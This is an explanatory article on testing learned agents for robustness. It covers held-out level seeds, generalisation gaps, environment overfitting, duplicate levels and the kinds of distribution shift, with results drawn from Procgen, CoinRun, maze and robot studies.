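# Robustness testing of learned agents: held-out seeds, shifted environments and what makes an out-of-distribution test fair

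## What it means to test a learned agent: environments, seeds and distributions

A learned agent is a program whose behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written rules. Some agents learn by trial and error from rewards, which is called reinforcement learning. Others imitate demonstrations, such as recordings of a person steering a robot arm, and some start from a large pretrained language or vision model. A robustness test checks whether the agent still works in environments it did not train on, such as a new game level, a slippery floor or an unfamiliar car. What the score means depends on how the new environments relate to the old ones and on which sources of randomness the researcher allowed to vary.

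### Policies, episodes and returns

Reinforcement learning usually describes an environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines an MDP by its states, actions, reward function, transition function (the probability of each next state) and distribution of starting states.

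The agent's policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of taking action a in state s. An agent with a camera or a partial view receives an observation in place of the full state, and its policy may also draw on a memory of earlier observations. An episode is one run of the interaction, from a starting state until the agent reaches a goal or runs out of time. The return is the sum of the rewards along the way. Many algorithms shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which gives

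return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The environment is random, and often the policy is too, so the return varies from one episode to the next and testers average it over many episodes. When the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the mean undiscounted return is the success rate.

### A family of environments

A single MDP describes one environment, such as one maze or one robot arm at one table. Describing unfamiliar environments requires a collection of MDPs, and the usual tool is the contextual Markov decision process, introduced in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015). Their example was a website whose visitors click differently depending on age, location or device. The site may not know these traits, but they stay fixed during a visit, and Hallak and colleagues called them the context. A contextual MDP is a set of ordinary MDPs with the same states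 and actions, in which the context determines the transition probabilities, rewards and starting states. A modeller could instead add the context to the state, but because no action leads from one context to another, the enlarged MDP would consist of disconnected parts. Hallak and colleagues considered a separate small model for each context more compact.

Kirk and colleagues turned the idea into a framework for tests. They define the context as whatever specifies one particular version of the environment. It can be a level seed, which is the number a generator uses to build a game level, or a list of settings such as gravity and friction. A distribution over contexts gives how often each one comes up, and the researcher chooses a training set and a test set of contexts. In Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games with machine-generated levels, the agent trains for 25 million steps on 200 fixed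 levels and is then tested on levels from the generator's full range. The framework also applies outside games, for example to a medical treatment policy, where the context is the patient.

The agent may or may not observe the context. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (2025) tests an agent on racing vehicles absent from its training. This agent is given the context during training but has to infer it at test time, for instance from the interaction so far.

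Tests of this kind are normally zero-shot, meaning that the agent is not trained or tuned further on the test environments. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) states the rule as no gradient updates, so the network's weights stay fixed. A policy with memory may still adjust to an unfamiliar maze during an episode. Kirk and colleagues count that as zero-shot because adjusting is part of the finished policy's behavior.

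The generalisation gap compares the two sets of contexts. Write R(π, C) for the mean return of policy π over the contexts in a set C. Then

GenGap(π) = R(π, C_train) − R(π, C_test).

An agent that solves 95% of its training mazes and 70% of the test mazes has a gap of 25 percentage points. A gap can appear even when the training and test mazes come from the same distribution. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the limited number of training environments, because training raises the return on those particular instances, quirks included, and the test instances have different quirks. If the two sets are identical, the gap is zero by definition, whatever the agent has learned. An agent that acts at random will also have almost no gap, so papers should report the test return along with the gap.

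### What a seed fixes

Computers imitate chance with a generator that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence of random-looking numbers, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. An experiment with a learned agent uses several such sequences, and varying each one tests something different, so a phrase like "averaged over ten seeds" is ambiguous.

Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, used three separate kinds of seed in a grid world. The agent sees a 5 × 5 patch of a 7 × 7 grid and has 32 steps to pick up a red ball, with a green key as a distraction. A level seed (he calls it a map seed) fixes the walls and the positions of the agent and the objects. A training seed fixes the network's initial weights, the order of the training maps and the agent's random choices during training. A sampling seed fixes how actions are drawn from the policy's output probabilities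 in the test episodes.

Changing each type of seed measures something different, so one test cannot replace another. If a tester freezes the weights, keeps the map and changes only the sampling seed, the spread of results shows how steady the agent is on that map. Changing the level seed with the weights still frozen shows how the agent performs across maps, which is what most people mean by generalisation. Changing the training seed, with the training procedure and test maps held constant, shows how much the outcome of training varies from one run to the next.

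Reveron-Fonseca estimated how much each source contributes. For training seed s, map m and replay r he wrote the outcome of an episode (1 for success, 0 for failure) as

y(s, m, r) = μ + a(s) + b(m) + ab(s, m) + e(s, m, r),

where μ is the overall mean, a is the effect of the training run, b the difficulty of the map, ab the extent to which some runs find some maps easier than other runs do, and e what is left when the same weights meet the same map again. He trained 30 agents without memory and replayed each three times on 64 test maps. The variance from replaying came to 0.131, that from the map to 0.091, and the run-by-map term to 0.018. The training run itself contributed 0.003. So for the success of a single episode, the map mattered nearly thirty times as much as the training seed. The proportions belong to one task and a very small network and will differ elsewhere. But they make it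 plain why ten training seeds on a handful of maps are weak support for a statement about new maps.

Researchers can partly choose what counts as randomness inside an environment and what counts as a difference between environments. In the grid world above, the starting position belongs to the map, so two starting positions make two environment instances. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, instead group start states with simulated noise under the seed of a single environment. Both choices are valid. Kirk and colleagues note that, in theory, any simulated environment with random events could be treated as a family of fully predictable ones, with the random seed as the context. They decline to treat it that way because nobody controls the noise in the real world. Researchers can also do the reverse and treat the whole family as a single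 environment with a hidden, unchanging piece of state.

Imagine a maze where the floor makes the agent slip on about one step in ten. If the slips are drawn afresh in every episode, they are a feature of all mazes, and a test on new mazes is a test on new layouts. If the researcher instead fixes a sequence of slips for each training maze, the agent could in principle learn when they come, and an old maze with a new sequence would be a new instance. This choice may change the size of the generalisation gap even when the maze and the learning algorithm stay the same, so a test report should state which quantities make up an instance and which vary freely within it.

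### Old mazes, new mazes and a changed generator

Staying with mazes, suppose an agent has trained on mazes from one generator. A tester has three options.

The tester can run the agent on the training mazes again. This shows whether training worked and gives the training score needed to compute the gap, but an agent that has memorised routes can also score highly. The tester can instead use held-out seeds, which are level seeds kept out of training, to draw new mazes from the same generator. This is an in-distribution test because each kind of maze is as likely to appear as it was in training. Or the tester can change the generator, for example to make longer corridors or leave gaps in the walls. Only this is an out-of-distribution test, also called a shifted test. Under the definitions here, performance on held-out seeds is not out-of-distribution, even though the agent has "never seen"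 the levels. Describing it that way, as people do, makes the claim sound larger than it is.

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) ran almost exactly this experiment in *Beyond Semantics* while studying the reasoning text that models write before an answer. Their unusual agent is a language-model-style network that receives a full description of a 30 × 30 maze and writes out the whole plan at once. It learned from 500,000 demonstrations, each containing a record of a search algorithm's steps and the resulting path. They trained one network on mazes from Wilson's algorithm, which picks uniformly among all loop-free mazes on a lattice. They trained another on mazes in the style of Searchformer, an earlier maze-solving model, where a random 30% to 50% of the cells become walls and loops are allowed. They then tested both networks on 1,000 mazes from each of five generators.

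| Generator of the test mazes | Correct plans, trained on Wilson mazes | Correct plans, trained on Searchformer-style mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 79.9% | 40.8% |
| Kruskal (no loops, many short dead ends) | 83.2% | 44.6% |
| Depth-first search (no loops, long corridors) | 54.0% | 19.9% |
| Drunkard's Walk (open caves with loops) | 0.0% | 62.1% |
| Searchformer-style (scattered walls) | 0.0% | 56.2% |

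Whether a test is out-of-distribution depends on the network's training set. The same 1,000 Wilson mazes are an in-distribution test for one network and a shifted test for the other.

The Wilson-trained network's results also vary widely across the shifted tests. It did about as well on Kruskal mazes as on new Wilson mazes (the difference of about three points could easily be luck at this sample size), lost a third of its score on depth-first mazes and failed on every cave. This is probably partly because the shifts are of different kinds. Wilson's algorithm could have produced any of the Kruskal or depth-first mazes, though with different odds, since all three algorithms make loop-free mazes on the same lattice. It could never produce the caves, which contain loops and open chambers. All three tests change the distribution, but a report that the agent "generalises out of distribution" would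 be true only for some of them, such as the Kruskal mazes, and false for the caves.

Selecting harder mazes from the same generator can be enough to shift the test distribution. In a separate experiment, Valmeekam and colleagues trained a network on Wilson mazes whose search records ran from 1,000 to 3,500 tokens (the word-like units that such networks read and write). The network found a correct plan for 67.8% of held-out mazes in that range, but for only 16.2% of Wilson mazes with records of 4,000 to 4,500 tokens.

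Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, object to using the label "distribution shift" alone, because it means only that test conditions differ from training conditions. It doesn't specify whether the starting states, the observations, the transitions or the rewards have changed. A result such as "solves 54% of depth-first mazes after training on Wilson mazes" is more useful than "robust to distribution shift", which is hard to check.

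### A claim about an agent and a claim about a method

Showing that an agent solves new mazes takes a different experiment from showing that a training method produces agents that solve new mazes. Patterson and colleagues explain the difference with laboratory rats. An agent corresponds to a single rat in a maze, and an algorithm with all its settings chosen corresponds to a subspecies. The algorithm can produce many agents, which differ in their initial weights and in what happened to them during learning. Testing one agent is therefore not enough to describe the algorithm, just as watching one rat is not enough to describe its subspecies.

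Agents trained with the same algorithm can differ more than their average return suggests. Patterson and colleagues trained 1,000 agents on Mountain Car, a toy problem in which an underpowered car has to get out of a valley. They used DQN, a widely used algorithm that estimates the value of each action with a neural network. Most of the agents ended with a return near −450, and a smaller group ended near −250. The mean was about −425, which is typical of neither group.

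The same variation appears in robot experiments, which have far fewer trials. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) used several kinds of policy to have a low-cost arm put a green ball in a basket. For one of them, SmolVLA, a compact pretrained model that takes images and an instruction, he trained four copies on the same 50 demonstrations with different training seeds. They succeeded in 3, 9, 3 and 6 of 10 attempts. Some of that variation is measurement noise. When he re-tested a single checkpoint (a saved copy of a trained model) on the same ten ball placements, the two success counts differed by 2 on average. Noise of that size does not easily explain the gap between 3 and 9, and a test of whether all four copies share one success rate gave p = 0.022. The result from the copy with 9 successes would be a poor guide to the method if published alone. Even as a measure of that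 copy, it would need a fresh test, because the copy stood out partly through luck.

*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) makes this distinction by measuring variation across training runs separately from variation across repeated runs of a fixed policy. To test a claim about one agent, the tester freezes its weights and runs it in more environments and episodes, because training more agents doesn't help test that claim. A company that is about to deploy one particular policy needs this kind of test. A researcher who recommends an algorithm to others has to train it repeatedly and test every resulting agent, including the bad ones.

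Using several training seeds may not be enough to support a general claim about a method. All of Reveron-Fonseca's runs trained on the same 64 maps, and Cowling's four copies learned from the same demonstrations. Varying the seed in this way shows how much results depend on luck in the learning process, but not how much they depend on luck in the choice of training material. To say how a method performs with 64 maps in general, one would also have to train on newly drawn sets of 64 maps.

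### Environment overfitting

For most of its history, reinforcement learning did not separate training environments from test environments. Researchers trained an agent on a game or a simulated robot and reported its score on the same one. Held-out test sets had long been standard in supervised learning, where a model learns from a fixed set of labelled examples. Reinforcement learning seemed not to need them, because a simulator provides fresh experience for every evaluation.

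In 2011 Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues argued in *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* that unlimited experience was itself a problem, because a designer with free access to the simulator can try any number of learning rates and state representations until the algorithm suits that one environment. They called this environment overfitting, which occurs when a learning algorithm is so customised to the evaluation environment that it does poorly in others it was meant for. They credit Emanuel Falkenauer with identifying the problem in 1998 as "method overfitting". Their extreme case is an "algorithm" for Mountain Car that learns nothing but plays the known best policy from the first step, and so beats every competitor that has to learn.

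Their remedy was to sample environments from a generalized environment, which they define as a set of environments Θ with a probability distribution μ over it. These correspond to the contexts and context distribution described above. The designer tunes on some samples and the evaluator tests on new ones. In the "open" version, the designer knows the distribution. In the "secret" version, the designer gets only a fixed batch of tuning environments, which protects better against overfitting but requires a trusted third party to keep the rest hidden. They consider it acceptable to specialise to the target distribution, which they call fitting, and use "overfitting" for specialising to the evaluation in a way that worsens performance on the target distribution.

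As a demonstration, they compared three ways of dividing an environment's measurements into cells for learning. One version adapted to the range of values it met, another used a single very wide range, and a "cheater" knew the correct range in advance. Using randomised variants of three classic problems, they tried 3,024 settings of each version on 25 sampled environments and tested the best settings on 100 others. The adaptive version beat the wide-range one on all three problems and roughly matched the cheater. They admitted that they had designed the comparison to favour adaptation. They argued that a single environment could not have shown the advantage, because a designer would have looked up the range.

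In these trials the agents still learned inside each test environment, for 70,000 steps, so the trials tested learning algorithms rather than the zero-shot performance of finished policies. Later work on zero-shot generalisation still sampled the environments but no longer let agents learn during testing. Ten years after these trials, Kirk and colleagues found that much of the field still scored policies on the same environment used for training. They proposed making held-out seeds the standard for all of reinforcement learning, with the older practice as a special case.

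## Testing on held-out seeds

Running an agent on held-out seeds shows whether it learned the game or only its training levels. The score depends on many details of how the test is set up, and researchers often leave some of them unstated.

### The procedure

The tester first fixes the generator's version, difficulty setting and every other option, because a seed identifies a level only in combination with them. In *Driver Dojo* (2022), a driving simulator for reinforcement learning, a user can limit how many street maps and how many traffic situations the agent cycles through. Changing either limit changes the levels that the seed produces, so a user who asks for 100 maps gets different maps with one traffic situation each than with two. A tester therefore needs both the seed and the limits to rebuild the test.

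The same simulator uses separate random number generators for maps and traffic, and a master generator gives both a new seed at every reset. Agents tested under the same seed therefore get the same sequence of maps. If one generator served the whole simulation, an agent that drove for longer before crashing would use more random numbers, and its next map would differ from the one a worse driver gets.

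Next, the tester draws three separate pools of level seeds for training, tuning and testing, with no seed in more than one pool. The test pool stays unused until the agent is final. In Procgen, this takes two settings per environment. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) trains on 200 levels starting at level 0 and tests on unlimited levels starting at level 200. *DRED* (2024), which proposes a way to design training levels, tests on the full range of levels except those used for training.

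The tester then logs the pools and the generator's settings, and the write-up should state which pool each score comes from. In *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026), the "evaluation return" on Procgen is the score on the 200 training levels, played in a separate copy of the environment. The paper states this, but a reader who saw only the label could mistake the return for a held-out score.

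Finally, the tester freezes one checkpoint and runs it on the test pool. Some projects skip this step. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, audited the released code of twelve Procgen projects. Eleven of them test on held-out levels, but six of those eleven report a running average collected during training. None of the six trains on the held-out levels, so no test data leaks into training, but the average mixes results from several versions of the agent and isn't the score of any single one.

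A frozen agent's score can depend on how the tester chooses its actions. The tester can either sample actions from the policy's output probabilities or always take the most likely one. On miner, one of the Procgen games, Keshari's agents scored 5.93 on held-out levels with sampling and 0.60 when they always took the most likely action, with the same weights. Random button presses scored 1.17. Either method is legitimate, but the tester has to report which one they used and apply it to both the training and test levels.

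The random choice of test levels needs its own seed. By default, Procgen picks new levels each time. When Keshari compared two network designs on the game heist, he tested the same checkpoints on three separate draws of held-out levels, and the p-value for the difference in test return ranged from 0.028 to 0.27. A researcher with only one draw could have reported a significant difference or none, depending on which levels were drawn.

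### One training level, a few hundred, or nearly all

When a generator accepts only a seed, the researcher cannot choose what varies between levels. Kirk and colleagues point out that the only real decision left is how many levels to train on, and they distinguish three protocols.

A researcher can train an agent on a single level and test it on the whole range. Success would be impressive, because the agent would have worked out the game from one example, but failure shows little about the learning method, since one level may not contain everything the others require. Kirk and colleagues found no benchmark of purely seed-generated levels that works this way, and they suspect it is too hard. Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018), in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, ran a similar test with a hand-designed level of a Zelda-like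 dungeon game. Their agents scored 6.97 out of 8 on that level. On the four other hand-designed levels, they averaged between −0.58 and 0.07, mostly worse than random play.

Alternatively, the researcher can train on a small fixed set, such as Procgen's 200 levels. The agent could memorise a set of this size, so the test score measures how well a method generalises from limited training data. Researchers can use this protocol to compare methods as long as they all train on the same number of levels.

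The third protocol trains on every level except a held-out few. Researchers commonly use it with MiniGrid, a suite of small grid worlds, and with environments based on the dungeon game NetHack. An agent that sees a new level in almost every episode gains little from memorising any of them, and Kirk and colleagues regard the held-out score as a test of how well the training worked and only weak evidence about generalisation. The protocol suits a developer who can generate unlimited levels and wants to know how well the finished agent plays, but it doesn't show how well the agent would have played if trained on only 200 levels.

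### What happened when researchers held levels out

In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) built a maze game to test how well training scores predict performance on unseen levels. Each maze contains two objects worth +1 and two worth −1. Collecting a key adds 0.1 and ends the episode, so the best possible score is 2.1. Running out of time subtracts 1 point. The level seed determines the maze's starting layout. The researchers trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels and tested them on a separate pool of levels.

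They also tested for memorisation. In some training levels they flipped the sign of each object's reward with probability p, using the level seed so that each level always had the same flips. At p = 0.5 an object's appearance does not predict its value, so an agent can score well only by remembering each level. They rescaled the rewards to keep the maximum at 2.1 and left the test levels unflipped. The table gives average scores in the simplest mazes for the three convolutional networks (a type suited to images) with the highest training scores.

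| Training levels | Training score, normal rewards | Test score, normal rewards | Training score, random signs | Test score, random signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

With normal rewards, all the agents looked perfect in training, but their test scores ranged from below zero to perfect. Test scores also depended on the type of network. Fully connected networks, which aren't built to treat an object the same way wherever it stands, also reached 2.1 in training, but after 1,000 levels they scored 1.6 on the test, compared with 2.0 for the convolutional networks.

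The random-sign columns show that these networks can memorise about 1,000 levels almost completely, but they do not always do so. When trained on the same 1,000 levels with normal rewards, the agents scored 2.0 on new mazes, so they must have learned mostly the general rule. Flipped rewards measure only the capacity to memorise, so held-out levels are needed to check whether an agent relied on memorisation.

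Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, applied the method to CoinRun, a video game in which a character must get past obstacles from the far left of a level to a coin at the far right. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and also on an unlimited supply. They did five training runs for each setting, each on a newly drawn set of levels, so the averages also account for chance in which levels were drawn.

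| Training levels | Small network: training levels solved | Small network: new levels solved | Larger network: training levels solved | Larger network: new levels solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 67% | 99% | 67% |
| 500 | 98% | 71% | 99% | 80% |
| 2,000 | 93% | 76% | 98% | 91% |
| 16,000 | 89% | 88% | 98% | 98% |
| Unlimited | 91% | 90% | 98% | 98% |

The small network's gap between training and test scores shrinks from about 33 points to 2 as the training set grows from 100 to 16,000 levels. About a third of that reduction comes from a falling training score, so the change in the gap overstates the improvement on new levels.

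The number of training levels an agent needs depends heavily on the game. In the same study, agents trained on 1,000 randomly generated mazes solved 92% of them and 68% of new ones, and the gap closed only with around 128,000 training mazes. These agents saw only the 9 × 9 patch of cells around them and had to remember where they had been.

A year later, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 games that includes CoinRun, in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and found strong overfitting to the small sets in almost every game. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance. For routine use, they recommended 500 training levels at the hard setting, near the point where generalisation begins to appear, and 200 at the easy setting.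 The usual Procgen test therefore deliberately trains agents on too few levels to close this gap, so that better methods can stand out. A large gap on this test does not mean the same agent would fail after training on more levels.

In another experiment, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels. Every episode began on the same first level, and the agent reached the next level only by completing the current one, roughly as in Atari games. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels, and the training curves looked like steady progress. But when the levels were put in random order at test time, the results showed that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

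Overfitting was milder in simulated physics tasks. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 1 to 100 seeds and tested them on 100 others. They call the first group "training seeds", but these are level seeds in the sense used here because each one fixes a starting state or goal position. On Thrower, where a robot arm throws a ball into a box, the average test return (closer to zero is better) was −101 after training on one seed, −75 after two, −53 after five and −50 after 100. Training on five seeds therefore worked nearly as well as training on 100. But when the task had five randomly placed boxes and a signal indicating the target, a gap between training and test performance remained even with 100 training seeds.

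The authors suspect that agents generalise easily in such simulators because there is little irrelevant detail. To check, they had an agent identify photographs and handwritten digits by uncovering one patch at a time. With the digits, a gap between training and test performance remained after training on 10,000 images. A few dozen seeds may therefore be enough for a simulated arm that receives its exact joint positions, but far too few for the same arm with a camera.

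Keshari's September 2026 study found that results still vary widely between games. He trained agents with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on 200 levels of each of eight Procgen games and tested them on 100 held-out levels. He also measured how random button presses scored on the same levels. On fruitbot, the agents averaged 22.9 on held-out levels, against −2.7 for random play. On heist, after 25 million training steps, they averaged 6.94 on the training levels and 3.00 on the held-out ones, where random play scored 3.15. A solved heist level is worth 10 points and an unsolved one is worth 0, so the agents solved about 69% of their training levels and 30% of the held-out ones, no better than random play.

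Without the random score, which takes minutes to measure, a return of 3.00 would look like partial generalisation. Keshari had limited computing power and left out some usual training aids, so current methods can achieve better figures than his. But he notes that the held-out heist score in the original Procgen paper also ends near the random level, so his heist result is probably not peculiar to his set-up.

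### Why added noise does not replace held-out levels

For years the field's main test bed was a collection of Atari 2600 games with no separate test levels. Almost all of these games are deterministic in the standard emulator, so the same button presses from the start always lead to the same result. An agent can therefore get a high score with an open-loop policy, which means it memorises a good sequence of presses and doesn't react to the screen.

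Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) demonstrated this in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* with an algorithm called the Brute. It keeps a tree of every sequence of actions and observations it has tried, replays the best one so far, and occasionally tries a random action to look for a better one. The Brute averaged 6,909 points on Asterix, compared with 3,501 for the neural-network method DQN, and 1,432 on Space Invaders, compared with DQN's 673. DQN scored higher on the other three games they tried.

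Machado and colleagues' remedy was sticky actions, where at each step the emulator has a 0.25 probability of repeating the previous action instead of executing the one the agent chose. With sticky actions, the Brute's average score on Asterix fell to 308 points, while DQN's fell only to 3,123. Older tests varied the start, either by having the agent do nothing for a random number of steps or by starting it in the middle of a game played by a person. Machado and colleagues considered this weaker, because the game is still deterministic after the start and methods like the Brute still do well.

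Sticky actions therefore expose an algorithm that depends on exact repetition, but neural networks can memorise in a less brittle way. Zhang and colleagues tested agents trained without noise on the mazes used in training, adding sticky actions, random starting positions, or both. In the simplest mazes, agents trained on 10 levels kept their high scores under all three conditions, even though they failed on new mazes. Making the actions stickier did not help distinguish them from agents trained on 10,000 levels.

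Their explanation is that a repeated action usually moves the agent only a cell or so off its path, and the network still responds sensibly in positions close to those it was trained on. They compare this to a "soft" lookup table. A random start far from the usual one is a bigger disturbance, and in the harder mazes it could reveal memorisation in an agent trained on 10 levels. This test missed agents that had memorised random rewards across many mazes, because those agents had learned to find their way from anywhere.

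Adding noise during training can help an agent generalize. In CoinRun, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues sometimes replaced the agent's action with a random one during training, which improved its score on new levels more than any of the standard remedies for overfitting they had tried. In the maze game, random starts during training helped only a little, and the agents still fitted randomly rewarded levels almost perfectly. The evidence that noise helped in CoinRun came from held-out levels. Testing with sticky actions on the training levels shows only how the agent copes with small disturbances in levels it has already seen.

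### Different seeds, same level

Two lists of seeds can have no number in common and still produce the same levels. A 5 × 5 room in which only the positions of the agent and the goal vary has 25 × 24 = 600 versions, so a million different seeds would produce each version about 1,700 times.

*Leveraging weights signals* (2025), which predicts from a network's weights how well an agent will generalise, uses different seeds for its unseen levels. Its MiniGrid task has few possible layouts, so it also adds random noise to the agent's observations. The noise doesn't move the walls, so an agent that has memorised a route may still be able to follow it. Larger generators rarely have this problem. Justesen and colleagues estimate that theirs can produce between 10⁸ and 10²⁴ different levels per game, depending on the difficulty setting.

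Suppose a generator has 1,000 distinct levels, all equally likely. An agent has trained on 200 of them and solves 95% of those and 60% of the other 800. If the tester draws test levels from all 1,000, a fifth of them will be training levels, and the expected score is

0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 60% = 67%.

The reported score on "unseen seeds" would be 67%, although the agent solves only 60% of unseen levels. The measured generalisation gap would be 28 points instead of 35. In general, the score is too high by the share of repeated levels times the true gap, so the error is largest for the agents that memorise most. A second agent that solves 70% of the training levels and 65% of unseen levels would score 66% on this test, ranking below the first agent despite being 5 points better on unseen levels.

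If a generator has enough levels, a test can draw from its full range, training levels included, with no measurable effect on the result. CoinRun has 2³² level seeds, about 4.3 billion, so a test that samples from all of them will almost never draw one of 200 training levels.

For a small generator, the tester should compare levels instead of seeds. The tester can build every level, compute a fingerprint from its walls, objects and starting positions, and drop any test level whose fingerprint also occurs in training. If the generator has only a few hundred levels, it is simpler to list them all and split the list. An old result can also be corrected if the share of repeats is known. If 20% of the test levels are repeats and the agent scores 95% on them, an overall score of 67% means it scores (67% − 0.2 × 95%) / 0.8 = 60% on the new levels. Fingerprints will not catch near-duplicates, such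 as a mirrored maze or one with different colours, so the tester has to decide in advance whether those count as new.

### The limit of a good score

A test on held-out seeds covers only what the generator varies. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the far right, so an agent that has learned to fetch the coin and one that has learned to run to the right will both pass on any number of held-out seeds. Telling them apart requires an environment where the coin is somewhere else.

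Justesen and colleagues found that good scores on generated levels did not show whether agents would also do well on levels designed by people. They trained agents on generated levels of Frogs, a version of the arcade game Frogger, and raised the difficulty as the agents improved. The agents won 57% of a set of generated levels at the hardest setting, but none of the five human-designed levels. In another game, Solarfox, agents trained on generated levels did about as well on the human-designed ones.

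The Thrower agents had a similar weakness. Those trained on 100 seeds did well on held-out seeds, with an average return of −50. When Zhang, Ballas and Pineau added random noise to the agents' observations, the return fell to −94 at the strongest setting they reported for the task. That is close to the return of agents trained on a single seed and tested without noise.

Adding more held-out seeds makes the estimate more precise but doesn't widen the range of conditions it covers. The CoinRun result is evidence that the larger network, trained on 16,000 levels, solves 98% of new levels from the same generator. This evidence is in-distribution, so it doesn't support any claim about levels from a different generator.

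## Choosing which conditions to change and by how much

To test an agent under conditions that the level generator never varies, a tester has to choose which part of the interaction to change, whether to change it before or during the episode, and how far to move it from the training conditions. Agents that cope with one kind of change often fail under another, so the result is hard to interpret unless the report states all three choices.

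### What changes

Wibowo and colleagues derive a list of possible changes from a single step of interaction. For state s, observation o, action a, next state s′ and reward r, the probability of the whole step is a product of five terms:

p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′).

A designer can change each term separately. The first term matters only at the start of an episode, because later states follow from the dynamics. Wibowo and colleagues built an example of each change in a 30 × 30 gridworld with ten obstacles and one target, where the agent sees only the cells around it.

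| Part of the interaction | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Start state | The agent starts on the bottom side | The agent starts on the right side |
| Observation | The view is centred on the agent | The view is off by one cell in both directions |
| Execution of the policy | The agent chooses actions from the network's exact outputs | The agent chooses actions from rounded outputs |
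| Dynamics | Obstacles stand still | Obstacles move one cell per step |
| Reward | −0.0001 for a move, −10 for an obstacle, +10 for the target | −0.1, −1 and +1 |

The execution row covers changes in how the policy runs, such as moving the network to a chip with lower numerical precision. If a worn motor distorts an action after the agent has chosen it, Wibowo and colleagues count that as a change in dynamics, because the same choice now has a different effect. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a toolkit of more than sixty simulated tasks with built-in disturbances, has a separate category for action noise. Either classification works if the report states where the noise enters.

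Researchers can classify the same visual change differently. Wibowo and colleagues treat a new wall colour as a change of start state, a moving lamp as a change of dynamics, and only a change to the camera or sensor as a change of observation. By that rule, none of the eleven studies they classified tested a change of observation. Kirk and colleagues count visual variation in general as observation, and found it in 53% of the 55 environments they surveyed. A report should therefore name the specific change, such as "new table texture" or "camera moved 10 cm". Only 35% of the environments in Kirk and colleagues' survey varied the dynamics, while 76% varied the state, probably because rearranging objects is easier than building an adjustable physics engine.

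In a zero-shot test, a frozen agent that doesn't receive the reward as an input will act the same when the reward changes, so only the scoring changes. The test becomes meaningful if the agent gets some indication of the new goal, such as an instruction to fetch the key instead of the ball.

A new start state can make an agent fail even when nothing else in the environment changes. Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, started agents from states that other agents had reached mid-run. They trained ten agents with each of four algorithms on each of four simulated robots. From each agent they took 200 runs, kept the 100 with the highest returns, and drew five states from each of those runs as starting points for the other agents.

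On the humanoid robot, agents trained with PPO failed 3.9% of the time when started from states they had reached themselves, and 81.6% of the time when started from states reached by other PPO agents. For agents trained with SAC, another standard algorithm, the failure rate rose from 0.9% to 38.0%. Recovery from these states was possible, since the agents that produced them rarely failed. On a four-legged robot, which is much harder to tip over, the failure rate of SAC agents rose only from 0.6% to 2.7%.

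Lan and colleagues saw that each humanoid agent kept its balance with its own upper-body posture, so an agent that took over from another had to change posture without falling. They also tested variants of PPO trained to withstand corrupted observations. These failed less often than plain PPO on the humanoid but more often on a two-legged walker, so robustness to corrupted observations did not reliably carry over to unfamiliar start states.

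### Before the episode or during it

A static shift stays the same for the whole episode, such as a floor that is slippery from the start. A runtime shift happens while the agent is acting, such as a gust of wind or a sensor that fails halfway. The same change in friction can test different abilities depending on when it happens. If it is there from the start, an agent with memory can work out the friction from its first few steps, but if it happens mid-episode, the agent has to notice that its earlier estimate no longer holds.

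Obstacles can move during an episode without causing a runtime shift. The shift is static if they follow the same new rule from start to finish, and runtime if they stand still until step 50 and then begin to move. Wibowo and colleagues add that there is no shift at all if the obstacles followed the same rule throughout training, even though the agent sees something different at every step.

If a shift is applied while the agent is running, the test has to specify when it occurs. Robust Gymnasium lets the user apply a disturbance at any step, at fixed intervals or at random. In one experiment, Gu and colleagues used a language model to feed false state readings to a PPO agent controlling a four-legged robot. Interference every 100 steps reduced performance more than interference every 500 steps, so the severity of a shift depends partly on how often it is applied.

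The timing of a disturbance also determines which episodes show how the agent handles it. If an agent falls at step 150, the episode doesn't test its response to a gust scheduled for step 200. The tester should therefore report how many episodes reached the disturbance, as well as the overall score.

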